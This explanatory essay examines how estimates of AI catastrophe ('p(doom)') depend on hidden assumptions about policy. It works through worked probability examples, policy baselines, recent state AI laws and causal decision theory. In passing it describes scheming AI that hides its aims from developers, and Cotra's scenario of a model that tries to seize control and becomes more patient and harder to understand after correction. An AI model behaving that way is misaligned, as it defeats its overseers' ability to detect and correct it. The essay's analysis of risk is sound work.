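# Policy assumptions inside estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe

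## What an unconditional estimate is and where policy enters it

P(doom) is an informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, such as humanity losing control of its future. The programmer Tim Tyler used the term in 2009 in a comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI risk. It was used mostly there and among AI researchers until 2023, when well-known scientists began to warn publicly of the danger after OpenAI released GPT-4. It reached a mass audience in September 2026, when a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The article also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction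 within a decade at over 10%.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) collected published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe ranging from 0% to 99.9%. Part of that spread reflects disagreement about the technology. Another part arises because the probability also depends on what governments, companies and researchers do about the danger, and people who give a figure seldom say what they expect these groups to do. Grey and Segerie count "institutional responses" among the assumptions to which estimates are highly sensitive. Policy in this wide sense includes treaties and laws, as well as a company's decision to delay a release or hire more safety researchers. A policy path is one possible course that policy, in this sense, could take over the forecast period.

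A p(doom) figure is a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability. Insurers can count past fires to price fire cover, but an AI catastrophe of this kind would happen at most once and has not happened yet. People can still have a credence in it, because a credence does not require a count of past events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that philosophers use probabilities to model states of opinion, and model learning as the updating of those probabilities. Someone with a credence of 20% in catastrophe finds it about as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 20 of which are red.

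Grey and Segerie point out that there is no standard method for arriving at such a number. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the columnist Tim Harford (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". We can still use the rules of probability to test whether a person's credences are consistent with one another.

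### Conditional and unconditional probability

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing assuming that another is true. For example, P(catastrophe | treaty) is the probability of catastrophe given that governments conclude a treaty to slow AI development, with the vertical bar read as "given". An unconditional probability makes no such assumption.

Suppose that a forecaster, Ann, imagines 100 possible futures that she considers equally likely. Governments conclude the treaty in 40 of them and not in the other 60. AI ends in catastrophe in 2 of the 40 futures with a treaty and in 18 of the 60 without one. Ann's probability of catastrophe is therefore 5% given a treaty (2 out of 40) and 30% given no treaty (18 out of 60). To get her unconditional probability, she counts the catastrophes across all 100 futures, which gives 20 out of 100, or 20%.

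The general form of this calculation is the law of total probability:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(path) × P(catastrophe | path)

The sign Σ means "add up over every policy path". The list must include every possible path, and the paths must not overlap, so that each future with a catastrophe lies on exactly one path and is counted once. For Ann the sum is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20. A realistic list would be much longer, because a treaty might come late, leave out a major country, or exist only on paper, but the sum would work in the same way.

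Ann's unconditional estimate of 20% is an average of the risks on her two paths, 5% and 30%, weighted by how likely she thinks each path is. "Unconditional" does not mean that the risk is 20% whatever anyone does, since it isn't 20% on either path. She should give up the 20% figure as soon as she learns which path the world is on.

### The forecast of policy inside the figure

Ann's total depends on three numbers. Two concern how dangerous AI is, and the third is a political forecast. The table compares her with three other invented forecasters.

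| Forecaster | Chance of a treaty | Risk given a treaty | Risk given no treaty | Unconditional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Ben | 10% | 5% | 30% | 27.5% |
| Carla | 90% | 5% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Dev | 75% | 5% | 65% | 20% |

Ben and Carla agree completely about the danger on each path but disagree about how likely a treaty is. Someone who saw only their totals would wrongly conclude that Ben thinks AI is nearly four times as dangerous as Carla does. Ann and Dev give the same total, but Dev thinks AI development without a treaty is more than twice as dangerous as Ann does. Their totals match because Dev is also more hopeful that governments will agree to a treaty.

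Reversing the calculation gives the chance of a treaty that a total estimate implies. If *w* is the risk without a treaty, *s* the risk with one, and *P* the stated total, that chance is (*w* − *P*) / (*w* − *s*). Someone who gives a total of 20%, and separately gives 30% without a treaty and 5% with one, implies a 40% chance of a treaty, even if they never thought about one. Someone who gives the same conditional figures but a total of 30% implies that a treaty has no chance. Most people would probably reject that forecast if they saw it stated. More likely, they estimated the risk in a world without a treaty and reported it as their overall p(doom).

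A probability of catastrophe that someone produced from the gut can still imply a policy forecast. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* calls such a number a summary statistic about one's thoughts, as opposed to the output of a computation that others could inspect. This is surely right as a description of how people come up with these figures. But the law of total probability still applies, because it requires only that a person's estimates be consistent, however they were reached. If the gut figure is consistent with what its author believes about the separate paths, a policy forecast follows by arithmetic. If it is not, the author has something to revise, and cannot know what until the paths are spelled out.

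The policy forecast affects the total estimate unless the risk is the same on every policy path. A forecaster can therefore ignore policy if they think advanced AI is harmless under every policy, or equally deadly under every policy. Either view includes the strong belief that no policy changes the risk, so nobody who recommends a treaty or more safety research to reduce the risk can consistently hold it.

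The same LessWrong post quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, who objects to exchanging p(doom) figures partly because "you want action-conditional doom", meaning a separate probability for each thing people might do. The post itself recommends distinguishing how hard it is to navigate superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) from how competently humanity will do it. This distinction corresponds fairly closely to the two factors in the law, since the difficulty affects the conditional probabilities and humanity's competence largely determines the weights.

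### Other ambiguities in p(doom)

A bare figure leaves more than policy open. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several things "p(doom)" can mean: the probability that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years, or that we die shortly after artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans in all areas) arrives, given that it does, or the same for superintelligence. King adds that there are "like 10 other things", and notes in a footnote that many people also use the term for risks from nuclear war and climate change.

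The time horizon alone can change an estimate a lot. Harford describes a forecasting project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, whose AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

Estimates also differ in the outcome they refer to. The forum post *Disambiguating Doom* separates the death of billions from human extinction, and both from the loss of much of the future's potential value. A commenter on King's post gives an example of how this can cause a misunderstanding. Alice says 90%, meaning the chance that humanity loses power to AI. Bob thinks she means the chance that AI kills everyone, and answers 5%. Both think disempowerment is very likely and neither is much worried about extinction, but Alice concludes that Bob expects humans to stay in charge.

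Estimates also differ in whether they take advanced AI for granted. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer a large survey of AI researchers. One of his objections was that some questions required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform a human on every possible task. Suppose a person gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by some date and catastrophe a 20% chance if it does, and sees no such risk without AGI. Their answer should be 20% if the question assumes AGI arrives by then, and 10% if the question makes no such assumption.

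This last ambiguity partly involves policy, because some policies aim to stop anyone from building the technology. Senator Bernie Sanders, for instance, has proposed a ban on superintelligence, as Axios reported. Suppose that the treaty prevents anyone from building superintelligence within the period in 30 of Ann's 40 treaty futures, while somebody builds it in all 60 futures without a treaty. If a questioner now tells Ann to assume that superintelligence arrives, she must discard those 30 futures. That leaves 70, including all 20 catastrophes, so her answer rises from 20% to about 29%. The share of treaty futures falls from 40% to about 14%. Ann hasn't changed her mind, but the assumption has removed most of the futures in which policy succeeded.

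### Why a definition does not settle the policy question

A speaker can remove the ambiguity about outcome and horizon by defining them, and after that nothing a reader does can change what the claim means. Harford recalls that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, prescribed two remedies for vague predictions, which were to tie the forecast to something measurable and to set a deadline. Hubinger's statement came close to meeting both, since it concerned the death of all humans within the next decade.

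This still leaves policy open. A decade is long enough for treaties, new laws, changes of government and changes of mind inside companies, and an unconditional estimate for the decade has to average over all these possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. The speaker can also fix the policy by saying "if present policies continue". That is often useful, but it gives the probability of catastrophe under those policies rather than the overall probability.

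King's list has no entry for policy. A commenter on the copy of King's post on the Effective Altruism Forum supplied one, objecting that p(doom) "isn't conditioned on anything we actually do about AI risk" and that the figure under effective global regulation might be far lower than the figure if we do nothing. Strictly speaking, an unconditional estimate does take account of both possibilities, in proportion to their likelihood. The commenter is right, though, that nobody can recover either of them from the bare number. (The same comment complains that the number makes people fatalistic, which is a separate argument.)

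Policy has no special status in the mathematics, and one could equally well sum over hypotheses about how hard it is to make AI safe. Another commenter on *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* considers the risk given that scheming arises (AI systems hiding their real aims from their developers), the risk given that it does not, and the risk given that a leading company behaves responsibly and has a three-year lead. Whether a given training method produces scheming is a technical fact that alarm cannot change, though alarm may lead people to choose another method. But a company's behavior is decided by people who can read p(doom) figures, so the forecast can influence the outcome it predicts, whereas a weather forecast cannot affect the rain.

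Some readers already treat the figure as a reason to act. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) admits that he has avoided the subject because he feared the obligations it might bring. He asks whether he could look his grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years. He reports the view of Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who has turned to AI safety, that a treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than mathematical research, but that the research is worth doing too. Cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

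Such effort would in turn change an estimate like Ann's. If enough people react to her 20% by pressing for a treaty, and its chance rises from 40% to 50%, her unconditional estimate falls to 17.5%, even though she has learned nothing new about the technology. This assumes that a treaty brought about in this way would lower the danger as much as her conditional figures suggest.

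## The policy baselines an estimate can assume

A policy baseline is the policy path, or the weighted mix of paths, that an estimate assumes, whether or not its author states it. In the treaty example, Ann's 30% assumes no treaty, her 5% assumes a treaty, and her 20% assumes a mix of the two. Forecasters can choose from at least six baselines, which everyday phrases don't distinguish well. For example, "if things carry on as they are" may mean that the effort people put into safety stays the same, or that it keeps growing as fast as it does now.

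### Forecaster A's three paths

Suppose Forecaster A divides the future into three policy paths and treats them as the only possibilities. On the weak path, companies and governments keep their AI safety efforts at today's level. On the moderate path, companies' safety efforts keep growing at their present rate, but governments place no new limits on AI development. On the strong path, safety efforts grow much faster and governments agree to limit the pace of development.

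| Path | Probability of the path | Risk of catastrophe on the path | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.3 | 40% | 12 points |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 20% | 10 points |
| Strong | 0.2 | 5% | 1 point |
| All paths | 1.0 | | 23% |

When someone asks for the probability of catastrophe, A can honestly give three different answers based on the same beliefs. The business-as-usual estimate, 40%, assumes that present levels of concern and effort continue. The expected-response estimate, 23%, averages the risk over every policy path, weighted by how likely each path is. It is the only strictly unconditional figure of the three, and the philosopher Toby Ord chose this reading for the risk estimates in his book *The Precipice*. The best-response estimate, 5%, is the risk on the best path that people could achieve.

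More than half of the 23% comes from the weak path, although A gives that path a probability of only 0.3.

The example assumes that the path governments take is not evidence about how dangerous AI is. A puts the risk on the strong path at 5% whether governments took it because of a clever campaign or because a frightening discovery left them little choice. In reality, such a discovery might be a sign that AI is more dangerous than A thought, which would change the figures.

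In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, estimates the risk of AI takeover under five plans that need decreasing amounts of political will. The first requires strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. In the second, the US government secures a lead of one to three years for that work. In the third, a leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In the fourth, the company leaves the problem to a small internal team with limited computing power. In the fifth, there is almost no dedicated effort. Greenblatt's estimates range from 7% under the first plan to 75% under the fifth. Calculating a single expected-response figure would also require his probability for each plan.

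### Leaving out one group's effort

A no-further-effort estimate is the probability of catastrophe if one named group makes no further effort while everyone else acts as expected. The group could be a charity, a company's safety team, or everyone who works full-time on AI risk. People sometimes describe this as the risk "if we do nothing", which listeners can easily mistake for the risk if nobody does anything.

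Suppose a campaign group is pressing governments for the limits on the strong path. A thinks that if the group stopped work today, the probability of the strong path would fall from 0.2 to 0.1 and that of the weak path would rise from 0.3 to 0.4. The estimate would then be 0.4 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% + 0.1 × 5% = 26.5%. This is far below the business-as-usual figure of 40%, because companies and other campaigners would still respond to the danger. It is 3.5 points above the expected-response figure, and that difference is the reduction in risk that A expects from the group's future work. Both figures include the effects of the group's past work, which can't be undone.

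The phrase "everyone else acts as expected" can be read in two ways, because other organizations might respond to the group's closure by hiring its staff. If A counts that response and expects it to make up half of the loss, the figure is 24.75%. If A assumes that everyone else does what they would have done had the group stayed open, the figure remains 26.5%. The first figure is a forecast for a world that could really occur, while the second isolates the group's own contribution.

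### Development without outside interference

Another baseline assumes that nobody outside the organizations building AI stops or slows them, and some surveys have included a condition like this in their questions. For Forecaster A, this baseline rules out the strong path. That leaves 80 of every 100 futures, 22 of which end in catastrophe, so the estimate is 27.5%.

Under this condition, developers may still spend more on safety or even pause by choice. A forecaster who expects them to do so could therefore give a lower figure for unimpeded development than for business as usual, as A does. The condition may also exclude more than safety policy. A question that rules out every disruption rules out wars and financial crashes as well as treaties, and these could also slow AI development. Excluding them makes dangerous AI more likely to arrive before a fixed deadline.

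A stricter assumption also rules out voluntary pauses. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, the AI risk analyst Ajeya Cotra assumes that companies are "racing forward", meaning that they aggressively train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined. Cotra also assumes a "naive safety effort", in which companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic and obvious precautions against an AI takeover. The third assumption, a technical one, is that training with human feedback on many varied tasks can produce AI able to transform science. Cotra argues that AI takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold.

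This conclusion is not Cotra's p(doom). She writes that she adopted the two assumptions about companies to see the underlying danger clearly, not because she believed them. In her experience, conversations about the likelihood of takeover tend to turn into conversations about how people would respond to warning signs, and she wanted to set that subject aside. She does doubt that the world will be much more careful, since she expects somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race ahead and everyone else to feel pressure to keep up. That doubt should inform the weights in an expected-response estimate, but her argument about takeover does not depend on it.

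### The best response achievable

The best-response estimate depends on whose response it assumes. A company's managers cannot bring about Greenblatt's plan for international cooperation on their own, so they cannot achieve the 7% attached to it. Their best response is the best plan a single company could carry out. If a forecaster reports a best-response figure without naming the actors, a company, a government and a voter may each believe that it describes what they could achieve.

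The best-response estimate also depends on how unlikely a path can be and still count as achievable. Suppose that A adds a fourth path, a worldwide halt to AI development, on which the risk is only 1%. A gives this path a probability of 0.01, taken from the strong path. The expected-response estimate falls only from 23% to 22.96%, but the best-response estimate falls from 5% to 1%. Because a single unlikely path can determine the best-response estimate, it is the easiest of these estimates to push down.

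A detailed description of a good path can be useful even when the path is improbable. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses one such description, a "positive vision" from the forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. A reader who finds such a plan convincing has a reason to lower their estimate of the risk that would remain if people followed it. Their overall estimate should fall only if they already gave the path some chance, or if the plan makes them think it more likely.

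### Freezing the level and freezing the trend

A business-as-usual estimate assumes that effort stays at today's level, while a trend estimate assumes that it keeps growing at a constant rate.

Suppose that 1,000 people work on AI safety this year and that their number is growing by 20% a year. If the number stays at 1,000 from now on, they will do 10,000 person-years of work over the next ten years. If the growth continues, there will be about 6,200 people after ten years, and the total work done will be about 26,000 person-years. Forecaster A places the fixed level on the weak path and the continued growth on the moderate one, so the estimate is 40% if "carrying on as we are" means a fixed level and 20% if it means continued growth.

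The trend estimate of 20% is also lower than A's expected-response estimate of 23%. A thinks that growth in safety effort could stall or speed up, and in this example the added risk from a stall outweighs the benefit of a speed-up. Continuing a trend is an assumption about policy, and it is a forecast only if the forecaster expects the trend to hold.

Both readings are less exact than they look. Growth of 20% means that the field added about 167 people in the past year, and that trend could continue in more than one way. If the field keeps adding 167 people a year, it will have about 2,700 after ten years, compared with about 6,200 if it keeps growing by 20% a year.

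"Level" is ambiguous too, because it can mean the number of safety workers or their share of the whole effort. Suppose the number of people building more capable AI grows by 30% a year, making it almost 14 times as large after ten years. If the number of safety workers stays at 1,000, their share shrinks to about a fourteenth of what it was. Keeping their share constant would take nearly 13,800 safety workers, more than twice as many as the 20% trend supplies. Someone who says "the same priority as today" may mean the share, while someone who says "the same effort as today" may mean the number of people.

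### Laws that have passed but are not in force

Researchers who use "business as usual" in a question usually have room for only a sentence of explanation. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. Their business-as-usual scenario supposed that organizations and governments "continue their existing practices" without additional AI-specific mitigations. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies because the scenario descriptions were brief.

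A law that has passed but not yet taken effect, like New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, is a good test of such wording. The act regulates developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state has already opened registration for large developers, and its attorney general announced an enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

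Illinois has a longer delay. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the largest developers need not publish a safety framework or hire independent auditors until January 1, 2028, after which the audits are annual.

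As of December 2026, no developer has had to undergo an Illinois audit. If business as usual means that everyone keeps doing what they do now, a ten-year estimate should assume no such audits. If it means that nobody makes a new decision, the audits begin on schedule in 2028, because the legislature has already made the decision. The second reading is closer to ordinary usage, since most of us would call repealing an enacted law a change of policy, but not letting it take effect on its scheduled date.

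Counting an enacted law still involves a forecast. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of December 11, 2025, in which President Trump directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". Present US policy therefore includes both the state laws and a federal effort to overturn such laws. If both continue, the outcome depends partly on the courts. Suppose A thinks that audits would cut the risk on the weak path from 40% to 36%, and that they have a 75% chance of surviving legal challenges. A's business-as-usual estimate is then 0.75 × 36% + 0.25 × 40%, or 37%. This is a weighted average over legal outcomes, although the estimate was meant to avoid political forecasting.

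The likely effect of a law also depends on enforcement. Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that New York's new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026. A business-as-usual estimate could assume an office of that size or the office that the state plans to build. Spangler also reports the governor's remark that the state could require further safeguards, such as an AI "kill switch". This possible requirement belongs in an expected-response estimate, weighted by its chance of becoming law, but not in a business-as-usual estimate under either assumption. Whether it belongs in a trend estimate is debatable, since one could argue that the trend is for states to keep adding duties.

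New York's law also complicates the idea of unimpeded development. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the costs. The law is worded as a prohibition, but a developer can comply by filing the statement and paying. Few forecasters would think this slows AI down, but they might disagree about whether a law that made developers wait for an auditor's approval before each release would do so.

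The meaning of "business as usual" changes as new laws pass. New York's legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor had not signed it when Saeri and colleagues ran their first round that September, so an expert could reasonably have left it out of the baseline. If the same expert answered the same question in December 2026, the law would probably count as existing policy, and their estimate might be lower even if their view of AI had not changed.

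A law's effect can also change without an amendment. The Illinois act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the act will cover fewer of them. Its influence could also extend beyond the state. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) argues that the similar laws of California, New York and Illinois amount to a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their models in those states as well as elsewhere.

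### Commercial safety work and reactions to accidents

Companies do some safety work because customers demand it. A business will not buy an AI system that deletes its code at random, so the developer has reason to fix that problem even if no one there worries about catastrophe. Business as usual should therefore include this work, as Cotra's "naive safety effort" explicitly does. She thinks the obvious methods could be enough to deal with such everyday failures, as well as prejudiced speech and the promotion of self-harm, without removing the danger of takeover.

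Commercial safety work will probably grow as companies sell AI for more important tasks. The definition of business as usual refers to present levels of both concern and effort, but effort on reliability can rise while concern about catastrophe stays constant. A forecaster who fixes total effort at today's level would have to assume, implausibly, that companies pass up profitable improvements to their products. It seems more sensible to hold concern constant and let commercial work grow. How much this lowers the estimate depends on whether methods that make AI reliable in everyday use also prevent a takeover, and Cotra's argument gives reasons to doubt that they do.

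Accidents also complicate a baseline in which AI companies carry on as usual, because a company would still correct a model that misbehaves. In the story Cotra uses to illustrate her argument, an imaginary company catches its model trying to seize control and trains it against doing so, without becoming more concerned in general. Cotra expects this routine correction to make the model more patient and its behavior harder to understand, so even if a baseline includes a response to accidents, that response may not make anyone safer.

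A new law or a pause in development after an accident would be different, because it would need people to become more worried than they are now. The line between the two reactions is not always clear. Under the Illinois act, as Morrison Foerster explain, developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. From 2029, a state agency must also publish an annual report on such incidents and recommend updates to the act. Existing law requires these reports and recommendations, but adopting the recommendations would be a new decision by the legislature, though one prompted by the existing law.

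Suppose Forecaster A gives a 50% chance to a visible but limited accident, early enough that the response would move the world from the weak path to the moderate one. If business as usual excludes that response, A's estimate is 40%. If business as usual includes it, the estimate is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20%, or 30%, again assuming the accident reveals nothing new about the danger.

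## Learning that a policy happened and bringing it about

The phrase "the risk if governments do nothing more" is ambiguous even after a forecaster has defined "nothing more". It can mean the probability of catastrophe the forecaster would give on learning that governments had done nothing more. This is a conditional probability, and it includes any evidence the inaction gives about the danger. The phrase can also mean the probability of catastrophe if some outside force kept governments from acting without changing the danger itself, which is an intervention probability. Forecaster A's figures were the same on both readings only because that example left out the evidence a government's choice gives about the danger.

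### A policy that signals danger

Suppose a forecaster believes that AI is either very dangerous or mildly dangerous, with equal probability. Governments see some of the warning signs, so they have an 80% chance of taking strong action if AI is very dangerous and a 10% chance if it is mildly dangerous. In the very dangerous case, the risk of catastrophe is 80% without action and 50% with it. In the mild case, it is 5% without action and 2% with it. The table applies these probabilities to 2,000 equally likely futures.

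| Case | Futures | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very dangerous, strong action | 800 | 400 | 50% |
| Very dangerous, no action | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Mildly dangerous, strong action | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| Mildly dangerous, no action | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| All futures | 2,000 | 607 | about 30% |

If the forecaster learns that governments took strong action, 900 futures remain, and 402 of them (about 45%) end in catastrophe. If the forecaster learns that governments did not act, 1,100 futures remain, and 205 of them (about 19%) end in catastrophe. Learning of action therefore raises the estimated probability of catastrophe, even though action lowers the risk whether or not AI is very dangerous. This is because AI is very dangerous in 800 of the 900 futures with action, but in only 200 of the 1,100 without it.

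Now suppose that an outside force imposes strong action in all 2,000 futures. Catastrophe follows in 500 of the 1,000 very dangerous futures and 20 of the 1,000 mild ones, so the risk is 26%. If the outside force instead prevents action in every future, catastrophe follows in 800 of the very dangerous futures and 50 of the mild ones, so the risk is 42.5%. "The risk if nothing more is done" can therefore mean the 19% we estimate after learning that no action was taken, or the 42.5% that results from preventing action. We estimate a lower risk after learning of inaction than after learning of action, even though preventing action leads to a higher risk than imposing it.

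This reversal occurs once the probability that governments act in the very dangerous case reaches about 0.3, so they need not be very perceptive. If that probability were 0.2 instead of 0.8, learning that they acted would put the probability of catastrophe at 34%, and learning that they did not would put it at about 40%. Action would correctly look helpful, but the gap of about 6 points would understate its real effect of 16.5 points.

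### Pearl's do-notation and Gibbard and Harper's counterfactuals

*A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a 1994 paper by the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013), illustrates the distinction with a barometer. Someone who sees a low reading has reason to expect a storm, but someone who sets the barometer to that reading by hand learns nothing about the weather. Ordinary probability notation has one expression for both situations, so Pearl writes P(storm | low reading) for the observation and P(storm | do(low reading)) for the act.

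Pearl's method treats each variable as the output of a mechanism. In the two-danger example, the danger influences what governments do, and the danger and the policy together determine the risk. An intervention replaces the mechanism that normally sets policy and leaves the others alone. The policy then carries no information about the danger, so the forecaster keeps the original probabilities for the two cases:

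P(catastrophe | action) = Σ P(danger | action) × P(catastrophe | action, danger)

P(catastrophe | do(action)) = Σ P(danger) × P(catastrophe | action, danger)

Both formulas sum over the two levels of danger and differ only in the weights. With the example's numbers, the upper line is 8/9 × 50% + 1/9 × 2%, or about 45%, and the lower line is 1/2 × 50% + 1/2 × 2%, or 26%.

The two probabilities are therefore equal if governments are equally likely to act in either case. They are also equal for a forecaster who already knows which case holds. Someone certain that AI is very dangerous should say 50% with action and 80% without it, whether or not governments chose their course freely. So the two readings differ only if the forecaster is unsure about the danger and the policy is some evidence of it.

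In the extreme case, a policy with no effect can appear to make catastrophe certain. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof about a hidden cause that fully determines two other variables, neither of which affects the other. In the analogous policy example, the hidden cause would be whether AI is of a kind that is certain to cause a catastrophe. Governments would act exactly when it is, and their action would change nothing. If the probability of that kind of AI is 50%, learning that governments acted raises the risk estimate to 100%, while making them act leaves it at 50%.

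Philosophers had drawn a similar distinction earlier, in work on rational choice. In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978), Gibbard and Harper hold that a person facing a major decision should ask what would happen if they performed each act. They express the answer in counterfactuals of the form "If I were to do a, then c would happen". Dorst explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that their formula for the value of an act multiplies the desirability of each outcome by the probability that it would follow if the agent did the act, then adds the results. The probability of the counterfactual replaces the conditional probability of the outcome given the act. This is a version of causal decision theory, the view that people should choose acts for what they bring about.

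English grammar marks the same difference, though not reliably. "If governments did nothing, the danger was probably mild" is a sensible inference about the past. "If governments were to do nothing, the danger would probably be mild" is absurd, because inaction does not make AI safer. The usual wording of an estimate, "the risk if governments do nothing", could mean either.

### Averages and decisions

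Only conditional probabilities average back to the unconditional estimate. Governments act in 45% of the futures, so the average is 0.45 × 44.7% + 0.55 × 18.6%, or about 30%, which matches the unconditional estimate. The same weights applied to the intervention probabilities give 0.45 × 26% + 0.55 × 42.5%, or about 35%, which would be the risk if governments acted in 45% of futures regardless of the danger. The unconditional estimate is lower because governments in the example act mostly when AI is very dangerous, and action then removes 30 points of risk, compared with 3 points in the mild case.

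This affects the earlier method for inferring the chance of a treaty from a total estimate. The method works only if the two policy figures are conditional probabilities, and many forecasters asked about a policy would probably imagine imposing it rather than learning that it happened. In the example, a forecaster who gives 42.5% without action, 26% with it and 30% overall appears to expect action with a probability of about 74%, but the true figure is 45%.

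On the causal view, policy decisions should use intervention probabilities. Suppose that a campaign would raise the probability of strong action by 0.1 in each case, from 0.8 to 0.9 in one and from 0.1 to 0.2 in the other. The overall risk would fall by a tenth of the 16.5-point effect of action, from about 30% to about 29%. An analyst who kept the conditional figures and raised the overall chance of action from 45% to 55% would conclude that the campaign increases the risk to 33%.

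The no-further-effort estimate has the same ambiguity. A safety charity might close because its staff became convinced the danger was small, and a forecaster who learns of the closure should take that possibility into account. To judge what the charity's work is worth, the forecaster should instead imagine it closing for an unrelated reason, such as a donor's bankruptcy.

A forecaster who estimates an intervention probability assumes that the imposed policy would work as well as the same policy chosen by governments, and that nothing else would change. The first assumption may be wrong, because frightened governments might enforce a treaty better than reluctant governments that signed it because of a skilful campaign. If so, "do(treaty)" could describe more than one policy, and the forecaster has to say how the treaty would come about.

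### The evidential reply

Under evidential decision theory, people should choose the act with the highest expected value, calculated with probabilities conditional on the act. Applied directly to the figures of 45% and 19%, the theory seems to recommend that governments do nothing, to avoid the bad news that action would bring. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, recall the philosopher David Lewis's charge that the theory recommends "managing the news" and treats the ostrich as rational.

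An evidential decision theorist can answer that 45% and 19% are the wrong conditional probabilities for the person deciding. Suppose that governments rely on a confidential assessment, which comes back alarming with probability 0.8 if AI is very dangerous and 0.1 if it is mildly dangerous, and that they nearly always act if it is alarming and not otherwise. A minister who has read an alarming assessment should put the risk at about 45% with action and 72% without it. A minister who has read a reassuring one should put it at about 11% with action and 19% without it. Action lowers the risk in both situations, so an evidential decision theorist would recommend it. The 45% applies after an alarming assessment and the 19% after a reassuring one, so no minister has to choose between them.

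This reply works only if the minister's choice gives them no further evidence about the danger once they have read the assessment. That seems roughly right for most policy decisions, since officials can examine their own reasons for acting. An outside forecaster who has not seen the assessment should still use 45% and 19% when updating on news of what governments did.

The two theories still conflict when an act is evidence of something the agent cannot find out in another way. The standard case is Newcomb's problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* attributes to Robert Nozick. A predictor hands someone a closed box and offers an open box with $1,000 in it. The closed box contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to refuse the open box, and nothing otherwise. According to Price (2011), people who take both boxes give priority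 to causal beliefs, since the contents are already settled, and people who take only the closed box give priority to evidential ones. Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis that the evidential theory is flawed, but deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, because some rival theories also imply that the person should take only the closed box.

Some philosophers think that much of this dispute concerns how agents describe their own choices. Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argue that it depends on whether one conditions on an event or on an action to bring that event about. Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, explains that an agent who always maximizes conditional expected value will therefore follow causal advice if they see themselves as intervening, and evidential advice if they do not. Wolfgang Schwarz gives a medical trial as an example of intervention. People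 who choose a treatment for themselves may be unusually concerned about their health, but if researchers pay people to take it, their taking it is no evidence of such concern.

Huber argues in *Intervening is Conditioning* that an intervention probability can be treated as a special kind of conditional probability. Pearl's own method allows this, since it can add a variable for the outside force and condition on that force being at work. Both are then conditional probabilities, but their values don't change. The probability is still 45% given that governments acted and 26% given that an outside force made them act.

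### Conditional prediction markets

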